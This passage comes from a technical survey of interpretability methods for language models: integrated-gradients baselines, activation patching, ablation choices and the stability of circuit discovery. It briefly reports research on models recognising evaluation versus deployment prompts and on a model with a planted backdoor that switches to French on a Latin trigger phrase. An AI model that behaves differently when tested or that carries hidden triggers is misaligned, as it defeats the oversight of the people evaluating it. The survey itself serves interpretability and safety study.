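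Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared baselines directly in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* and reached a different conclusion. They studied a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text sounds, using zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines on 4,735 tweets, film reviews and personal stories. For each baseline, they measured how far the rating moved when they removed the highest-scoring words, and how well it was preserved when they kept only those words. The four baselines performed similarly, but the mask was consistently the worst by a small, statistically significant margin. They recommend the zero embedding, which also gave the output closest to zero at most text lengths.

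The near-zero test therefore favored the mask over padding in one model and zero over the mask in another, which suggests that the better baseline depends on the model. The results also don't show whether the four baselines ranked the words in the same order. Two lists with few words in common can change a rating by the same amount, so similar average scores are little help to someone who needs to know which word mattered most. Correlating the rankings would test their agreement directly. Sarpong and Commey cite a study that did this for six attribution methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but that figure compares methods rather than baselines. A sensible precaution is to treat the baselines as separate methods, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does when it tests zero and mask versions of integrated gradients side by side.

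Most chatbots are autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and never see a mask token in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that zero and padding embeddings are both off-distribution for these models, which were never trained to treat either one as an absence of information. The model in that paper is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask token gives it a natural baseline that ordinary chatbots lack. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives a possible example of the problem, in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave too much credit to tokens early in the text and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. This is a single illustration in a paper that proposes a rival method, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

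Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find the tokens responsible. The researchers asked two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models to label prompts "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and attributed the difference between the two logits to the tokens of each prompt, with zero embeddings as the baseline. In effect, the scores explain why the model leans toward "Evaluation" more on a given prompt than on a string of zeros. If the zero baseline inflates the scores of early tokens here too, the opening of a prompt will seem to trigger evaluation awareness more than it does. Computing the scores again with a different baseline would test this.

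The baseline can also affect what researchers do to a model. *GrAInS* (2025) uses integrated gradients to pick the tokens from which it builds steering vectors, and describes the baseline only by example, as a masked or zero embedding. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline in the software package Captum for integrated gradients. For a related method, it replaces every token with token 0, the first entry in the model's vocabulary.

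Expected gradients is a practical alternative for language models. *XU-RS* (2026) uses it to explain how uncertain a model is about an answer, with 256 training prompts as baselines for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another. The paper checks the results by setting the top-ranked token's embedding to zero, so the check makes its comparison with a zero vector instead of the training prompts used for the explanation.

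### A neutral point or a question

*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci et al., 2025) proposes a definition of the best baseline for a classifier with two classes. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, and within the range of the training data. It should also be the closest such point to the input, so that the line between them doesn't cross the boundary anywhere else.

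Their search algorithm starts at an example and checks which class the model favors. It then moves toward a randomly chosen example of the other class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5, and repeats this until it reaches the boundary. They tested it on four synthetic datasets, ranging from two-feature clusters and spirals to simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. On the two-feature data, it found the same boundary as a tool that computes the boundary exactly. Attributions were all positive when the baseline was the nearest boundary point, but had mixed signs when it was a distant boundary point or a point outside the data.

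Morasso and colleagues take the positive scores as a sign of reliable attributions, but in simple cases geometry guarantees them. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w_i$. The nearest boundary point then differs from the input by $c\,w_i$ in each feature, for some positive number $c$, so each attribution is $c\,w_i^2$, which can't be negative. For example, if a bank's model approves an applicant with a high income and large debts, the nearest rejected applicant earns less and owes more. The approved applicant's debts get a positive score because they are smaller than the rejected applicant's. If the baseline is instead an average applicant, who owes less, the same debts get a negative score. Using the nearest boundary point shows which changes would most easily reverse the decision, which is useful but only one of several things a loan officer might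 want to know.

Which point is nearest also depends on the units. In the shop, the closest point with zero revenue is (0, 3), which gives all the credit to price. If the shopkeeper records the price in cents, the input becomes (200, 3), the closest such point is (200, 0), and all the credit goes to quantity. Researchers usually rescale features before training, but how they rescale them is also a choice.

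The meaning of "neutral" also depends on the number of classes. With a thousand classes, a model that favors no class gives each about 0.1%, so a neutral baseline also scores near zero. With two classes, a neutral baseline scores 0.5, while a score near zero means that the model strongly favors the other class. The 2017 advice and the 2025 guidelines therefore lead to different baselines for the same two-class model. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only integrated gradients and only synthetic data.

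Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view. Their taxonomy sorts attribution methods by five choices, and the baseline answers the question "Compared to what?". They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They advise publishing the baseline and the other assumptions along with the scores, and offer a checklist for doing so. Higgs and colleagues also see an explicit baseline as an advantage, because it specifies the question being asked. A weather forecaster, for example, could compare today's conditions with the average for the date, a reference forecast or another run of the same model. On their three-variable weather system, integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that works quite differently, gave similar results when both used the average state as the baseline.

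Researchers can also design a baseline to answer a specific question. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) subtract the direction that represents a concept, such as stripes, from a model's activations and use the result as the baseline. The attributions then show how much the concept contributed to the prediction. The researchers expect the best baseline to differ between applications.

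The shop example favors this second view, since a rule that always picked the same baseline would give at least one of the shopkeepers the wrong answer. But some baselines are unacceptable even when the question is stated. Few people want to know how a prompt differs from a string of zeros, and a model's behavior on such a string may be meaningless. Morasso and colleagues are right to insist that the baseline resemble the training data. Even that isn't enough, because the formula uses the slopes at all the blends between the baseline and the input, and blending two ordinary photos doesn't produce an ordinary photo.

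A better baseline for evaluation awareness might be a prompt from real use that matches the test prompt token for token except in the features under study. The scores would then show which of those differences lead the model to classify the prompt as a test. Researchers who look for circuits already use integrated gradients in this way, with a corrupted prompt as the baseline.

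## The corrupted input in activation patching

Activation patching also uses a corrupted prompt as its contrast. It tests a model's parts directly by overwriting their activations, whereas integrated gradients relies on slopes.

### The three runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the method with the original prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. The patched run is the same as the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" back toward "Paris", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the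 two landmarks. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component they want to test, such as an attention head.

The usual score is based on the logit difference, *LD*, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose *LD* is 5 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The effect is 3/9, so patching this component restores a third of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

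The corrupted prompt affects every term except $LD_{clean}$. In Holland's notation, a new control changes only the number that the researcher subtracts. In activation patching, a new corrupted prompt also changes the patched run, because the model combines the restored activation with the activations that the corrupted prompt produces.

The score becomes unstable if the corruption barely changes the answer, because the denominator is close to zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, caps the most extreme 5% of scores at each end for this reason. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, keeps only pairs of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5, so its results describe only the prompts on which the corruption worked.

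Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the model loses the correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the two directions can pick out different components. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only if components A and B both have their clean activations. Restoring only A in the corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run removes it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A or B brings "Paris" back, but corrupting only one doesn't remove it, because the other is still clean.

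Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Real models contain backup heads that partly take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so the second test can make a head look less important than it is. Zhang and Nanda's experiments all restore clean activations.

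### Which name to change

Much of the evidence about corrupted prompts comes from a task with names. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the model should answer "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this well, and Wang and colleagues had already mapped the attention heads it uses. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt such a prompt, including these three:

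| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to | Which name appears twice, and so the answer | A name appears twice; the opening clause |
| When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to | No name appears twice | The opening clause |
| When Alice and Bob went to the office, Alice gave a book to | The names themselves | The first person named appears twice |

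Changing the second "John" to "Mary" can reveal components that track who should receive the book. It misses a component that detects only whether some name has appeared twice, because a name repeats in both prompts and the component's activation would be the same. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" instead can reveal that component, since it removes the repetition. But it also adds a third person, and the prompt no longer has a single right answer.

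Neither change can reveal how the model processes the opening clause. A language model like GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations for "When John and Mary went to the office" are identical whatever name comes next, and restoring them has no effect. To find where the model stores the names, a researcher has to change them in that clause.

The two changes also put the score on different scales. Suppose the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3 in the clean run. Changing the second name to "Mary" might shift this difference to −3, while changing it to "Alice" might shift it to 0. A patch that raises the difference by 1.5 then recovers 25% of the gap to the clean run in the first case and 50% in the second.

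Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of name matters in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. They detected seven heads when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", and five when they kept that name and replaced both names in the opening clause with unrelated ones. Only three heads were detected both times.

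The five heads included all three name movers, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Only one of them had shown up with the swap. The S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, were not among the five. This makes sense if the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers to a position in the sentence, since restoring them would not help when that position now holds "Bob".

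Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to consider several sets of corrupted prompts and track what each set leaves unchanged. They suggest narrow changes for exploring a model, and broad ones for confirming that a proposed circuit includes everything it needs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one corruption that changes the symbol of the correct answer and another that changes its content.

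In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) take the advice further. They studied models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles and designed five kinds of corrupted prompt. For example, one alters a fact the model needs to choose its next premise, and another alters the rules it must choose from. They also patched in both directions. For each decision in the reasoning, patching clean activations into about 3% of the heads restored most of the clean behavior, and corrupting those heads largely removed it. Heads that responded to the order of steps in the worked examples had weaker effects that varied more between models.

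### Noise or another word

When Meng and colleagues used patching in 2022 to find where models store facts, they corrupted the input by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The noise had a standard deviation about three times that of the embeddings. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt. Token replacement, such as putting "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower", requires a comparable prompt with the same number of tokens.

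Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. They restored the outputs of MLPs, the non-attention blocks in each layer, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect of restoring five neighboring layers together peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the claim that facts are in the early and middle layers. With token replacement, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across the different numbers of layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

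On the name task, they corrupted the second "John" with noise or replaced it with "Mary", and counted how many heads of each known type they detected:

| Type of head (number in the circuit) | Replacement, logit difference | Noise, logit difference | Replacement, probability | Noise, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
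| S-inhibition heads (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repeated name, and negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. With the logit difference as the score, noise and replacement gave different results for only one head. With the probability of "Mary" as the score, each method detected six heads, but only four were the same. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the names in the opening clause instead, both methods detected the same five heads by logit difference. In this task, the choice of which name to corrupt affected the results more than whether they used noise or replacement.

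Replacement and noise give different results under probability partly because replacement lowers the probability of "Mary" to 0.03 in the corrupted run, while noise leaves it at 0.13. At 0.03, a head that suppresses "Mary" has almost no room to lower the probability further. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it can still detect such heads.

They suspect that noise also puts the model off-distribution, and they looked for signs of this in the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacement preserves this pattern with the two names' roles switched, but noise makes the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalized logit difference back to 1.04 with replacement but only to 0.49 with noise.

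Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Noise doesn't always give the sharper peak. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly matched for multiplication.

The factual results may have another explanation. Noise removes everything about the subject, whereas swapping in "The Colosseum" preserves the information that the subject is a famous landmark in a European capital. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about changing "Angela Merkel" to "Joe Biden", noting that patching won't find components that respond the same way to any political leader. Part of the noise peak in GPT-2 XL could come from components that recognize landmarks in general. Noise would then be detecting a broader set of components,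 and not all of the gap between the methods would be error. The attention measurements can't settle this, because they come from a different model and task.

A fairer test would remove the same information without adding noise. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did something close to this with Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. When they replaced the phrase with noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or other garbage in 6 of 10 test cases. They reran their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the phrase with random common English words such as "the" and "of".

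At layers 7, 15 and 31, the share of the French signal that patching recovered differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. At layer 3, patching recovered 1% with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise damaged the other tokens of the phrase so badly that later heads could not use what the patch restored.

The paper concludes that all its claims about the circuit's structure survive. This is convincing for the later layers, but less so for where the signal first forms, since nearly half of the signal was already recoverable at layer 3 with common words. The paper also says noise inflates estimates at early layers, although at layer 3 it lowered them.

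Researchers still use noise on larger models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* applies it across the 64 layers of the models it studies and averages over 10 random draws. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one draw, but it doesn't make the noisy input more like normal text. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds to the concern, because a model that can recognize noise may respond to the noise itself as well as to the missing information.

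Changing the corruption doesn't always change the conclusion. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images with either noise or blur in models that process both images and text. In LLaVA-NeXT, switching the corruption moved the correlation between causal importance and spatial alignment from 0.04 to −0.02, but both values are so close to zero that they indicate a weak relationship.

### Zero, an average or a learned constant

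Researchers also test a component by ablation, overwriting its activation with a value that lacks the information they want to remove. If the value is a constant, they don't need a corrupted prompt, but they still have to choose the constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main options on the name task in GPT-2 small. In the table, $A(x)$ is the component's activation on prompt *x*.

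| Type of ablation | What replaces $A(x)$ | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The average activation over the task's prompts | 33.0% |
| Resample | The activation on another prompt chosen at random | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | The activation on a matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 100% |

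Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's proposal. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction and $M_A(x, a)$ its prediction with the component fixed at *a*, they look for

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(M_A(x, a),\, M(x))],$$

where *L* measures how far the two predictions differ and *D* is the distribution of prompts for the task. They find $a^*$ by gradual adjustment, usually starting from the mean.

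The argument for optimal ablation distinguishes two ways ablation can do damage: it deletes information about the prompt, and it can "spoof" the rest of the model by inserting false or incoherent information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete all the information the component carried about the prompt, so if one of them does more damage than optimal ablation, the excess must come from spoofing. By this reasoning, deletion accounts for at most about a ninth of the damage caused by zero-ablating the median component.

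By definition, no other constant does less damage on average than $a^*$. Resampling can't do less damage either, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by many constants. Counterfactual ablation could do less, because it uses a different value for each prompt, and that value may preserve useful information about that prompt.

Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do if the component ignored the prompt. Suppose a head has the same output on every prompt in the name task, and the model fails without that output. Mean and optimal ablation would leave the output unchanged, so the head would appear unimportant. Zero ablation would show that the model needs it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes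 both.

However, zero may not be a neutral value here, just as it may not be when used as a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary to the model, so zero ablation combines the loss of a head's contribution with any harm from the unusual value. *Thinking Sparks!* treats its zero-ablation results only as evidence about complete removal. It also reports that the versions of mean ablation it tried in preliminary experiments often barely separated one group of heads from another. Reporting this helps readers see that the other comparison would have given a less distinct result.

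Li and Janson also used a learned constant in place of Gaussian noise to retrace factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They tested groups of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt. The highest share of the correct answer's probability restored by any group rose from 20.2% with noise to 42.6% with the constant, while the average for groups centered on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The important layers therefore stood out more clearly without noise, whereas the MLP peak had flattened when Zhang and Nanda switched from noise to token replacement. But Li and Janson chose the constant separately for each group to maximize that group's recovery, which favors high scores.

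### Newer models

In some newer models, setting activations to their mean instead of zero makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data.

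Such agreement can be less informative than it looks. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared zero and mean ablation of units that respond to grammar in seven models. In five models, the effects of the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. But the mean activations in those models were almost zero, so the two methods were nearly the same intervention. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ substantially from zero.

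Switching from zero to mean ablation hardly changed the effect of ablating the grammar units, but it greatly increased the effect of ablating the randomly chosen control units. Zero ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points for the grammar units and 1.68 for the random units. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88 and 5.82, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They asked whether separate groups of neurons support language and three kinds of reasoning. For each of their tasks, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons using pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers. Then they ablated those neurons and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind:

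| Kind of task | Counterfactual ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Under all three methods, ablating a group of neurons did more damage to tasks of the same kind than to other tasks, which supports the claim that the groups are separate. The size of the effect depends much more on the method. For physical reasoning, it is eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under mean ablation. The largest loss is in formal reasoning under counterfactual or mean ablation, but in language under zero ablation. Han and colleagues used the same pairs of prompts to select the neurons and to supply the counterfactual values, so the choice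 of neurons may favor counterfactual ablation.

Counterfactual ablation did the most damage here, but in GPT-2 small it did only slightly more damage than the learned constant. Differences between the corrupted prompts probably explain much of this. Li and Janson replaced the names with random ones, so the inserted activations didn't favor a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues inserted activations from a prompt with the opposite answer, which they describe as "actively misleading". The models, tasks and scores also differ, so a direct test would have to use both kinds of corrupted prompt on the same model.

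## Circuits found with different counterfactual inputs

Patching measures how much one component matters for a task. A circuit includes many components and connections, so researchers have to combine thousands of patching results to identify one. Each result depends on the corrupted prompt, which some researchers call the counterfactual input.

### From scores to a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a model as a network of attention heads and MLPs. Each edge in the network carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

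The researcher first scores every edge on pairs of prompts. Let $a_e(x)$ be the activation that edge *e* normally carries on prompt *x*, and let $Y(x, a)$ be the model's result on *x*, such as a logit difference, when the edge carries *a*. The score that Méloux and colleagues use is

$$S(e, x, x_{corr}) = Y(x, a_e(x_{corr})) - Y(x, a_e(x)).$$

The researcher then averages the scores over many pairs to estimate each edge's importance, $\mu_e$, and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. Some methods keep every edge above a threshold, and others keep a fixed number of edges.

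Exact scoring takes a separate run of the model for each edge and prompt, so most researchers approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates an edge's score by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the slope at points between the two prompts, as integrated gradients does. ACDC, another common method, works backward from the output and removes each edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold.

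To compare two circuits, researchers usually use the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose five edges have average scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.10 with one kind of corrupted prompt, and 0.90, 0.60, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.10 with another. With a threshold of 0.30, the first circuit contains edges 1, 2 and 3, and the second contains edges 1, 2 and 4. The circuits share two of the four edges found in either one, so their Jaccard index is 0.5, even though no score changed by more than 0.02. The index is also 0.5 when a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 20-edge circuit, so it helps to know the circuits' sizes as well.

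### Changing only the contrast

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks: the name task, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to predict a later year than the one in the prompt. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompt pairs, and with EAP the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent pairs gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean, but that can still move an edge across the threshold if its score is close.

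When they redrew the prompts with the bootstrap, the average overlap between two circuits ranged from 0.33 for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama to 1.00 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit had a single edge. They suggest calling a circuit stable if this average is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. Of the eight model and task combinations they report, only the single-edge circuit would pass. They call the threshold tentative and say the field needs to discuss what a principled one would be.

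The paper also reports several versions of the search on the same data. Two differ only in what replaces an edge's activation, which is the activation from the corrupted prompt in one and an average in the other. The paper compares each circuit with a median circuit. In the cases below, the median circuit was identical to one of these two versions' circuits, so the figures also give the overlap between the two. The number of shared edges can be calculated from that overlap and the circuits' sizes.

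| Model and task | Edges with corrupted prompt | Edges with average | Edges shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 16 | 28 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 24 | 24 | 0.960 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 26 | 26 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |

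Where the two contrasts produce different circuits, the smaller circuit is a subset of the larger, so the circuits differ only in how many edges they include. Drawing a new set of prompts changed the circuits more than switching the contrast did, except in the last row, where neither had any effect. For Greater-Than, the overlap was 0.33 between circuits from redrawn datasets and 0.571 between circuits from different contrasts.

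The paper highlights a much lower overlap of 0.086 on Greater-Than. However, the two searches behind that figure also combined the scores differently, one with a sum and the other with a median, so the low overlap can't be attributed entirely to the different counterfactual inputs.

Méloux and colleagues found a bigger difference with a third contrast, the average computed separately for each position in the prompt. The resulting Greater-Than circuit had 33 edges and shared only 14 of them with the circuit from the ordinary average, an overlap of 0.298. It gave a different answer from the full model on 41% of prompts, compared with 19% for the ordinary-average circuit. On the name task, the position-by-position circuit shared two edges with each of the other two. But the name-task circuits had only six or seven edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so none of them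 explains much of its behavior.

In their noise experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings in GPT-2 small at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2, so a single circuit found at that setting is especially unreliable. One possible reason is that weak noise leaves the answer intact and strong noise destroys it, while intermediate noise can do either, depending on the random sample. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search at several amplitudes and reporting how the circuit changes.

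### The score of a finished circuit

The contrast matters again when researchers check a circuit. They usually ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, or how closely the remaining model matches the full one. For the name task, they often measure the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit preserves.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices involved in such a test. These include the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. When Miller and colleagues re-tested published circuits, including the one for the name task, small changes in method often gave very different scores. They concluded that the ablation partly determines the task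 a circuit has to perform.

Averages and corrupted prompts preserve what all the prompts have in common, so the circuit only has to supply what distinguishes one prompt from another, whereas with zeros it has to supply everything. In a later experiment, reported in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the name task with the same threshold throughout. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts and 2,195 when they were zero. The larger circuits were slightly less accurate, at 87.5% compared with 90.75%. This looks mostly like a change of estimand, since the two searches were for circuits that supply different amounts of information.

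Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance*, found that faithfulness scores for single prompts become unstable when the corruption barely affects the full model. Their score divides the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and original prompts by the same change in the full model, so, like the patching score, it then has a denominator close to zero. On one prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. Prompts with such extreme scores tended to have a smaller actual gap between the circuit and the model, so the scores don't show that those circuits failed badly.

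### One mechanism or many

If a search finds different circuits for the same task, the model may have several ways of doing the task, or the circuits may be different parts of a single mechanism. Someone who disables a circuit to remove an unwanted behavior needs to know which is true, because another mechanism could still produce the behavior.

Chen and colleagues argue that there is no unique mechanism. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could do the name task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both always gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Even with the penalty, they shared about twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes would, which is about 46.

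They then ran 20 searches without the penalty. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did. Both shares are below 1%, but they aren't comparable with an overlap between two circuits, because the number of edges common to all circuits can't rise as more searches are added.

The small set of shared edges is also evidence for the opposing view. With only the eleven shared edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded those three edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

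They reply that no single edge is essential, because the full model stayed at least 99.8% accurate after losing any one of the three. But its accuracy fell to about 31% when it lost any two, so the three edges look close to essential as a group. They also reply that the search did find accurate circuits without the three edges once they separated the prompts in which the correct name comes first from those in which it comes second. This separation introduces a possible confound, because if the correct name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by picking the first name without working out which name appears twice.

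Circuits also have less room to differ when they must reproduce more of the model's output. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two circuits for the name task was 0.064 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Each of their prompts lists five words, followed by a target word and ten distracting words, and then repeats the first five. The model has to continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the five repeated words with random ones. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times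 per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, but the overlap between circuits from different draws of words from the same band was not much higher, at 0.385. In all five models, overlap was at most 0.032 lower between bands than between draws from the same band.

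To test what the differences between the circuits did, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. If the edges had served a mechanism for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones. The researchers call this pattern, in which edges found in only one band also help on the others, "phantom specialization".

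Such a test is only convincing if it can also detect real specialization, so they trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorized table. Ablation confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In these models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

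The paper's evidence is weaker on whether any specialization remains. In the main experiment, edges helped slightly more on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The paper attributes this advantage to the use of corrupted prompts for ablation, because the advantage was not significant with zeros or averages. But with zeros, the three largest models nearly failed the task, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to reach significance. A small amount of real specialization is therefore still possible.

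Wu and colleagues changed the wording of the sentences instead of the frequency of the words. They found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

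Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts. Their circuits came from averages over whole datasets, which may hide differences between individual prompts. Estimation error also causes part of the instability. Wu and colleagues proposed a scoring method that accounts for how far an edge's activation moves at each step between the two prompts. With this method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more.

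Low overlap between circuits from different templates isn't enough to establish different mechanisms by the standard of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Wu and colleagues do report one case in which patching a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs instead encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. To support their general conclusion, they would need to systematically run the circuits from each group of templates on the other group.

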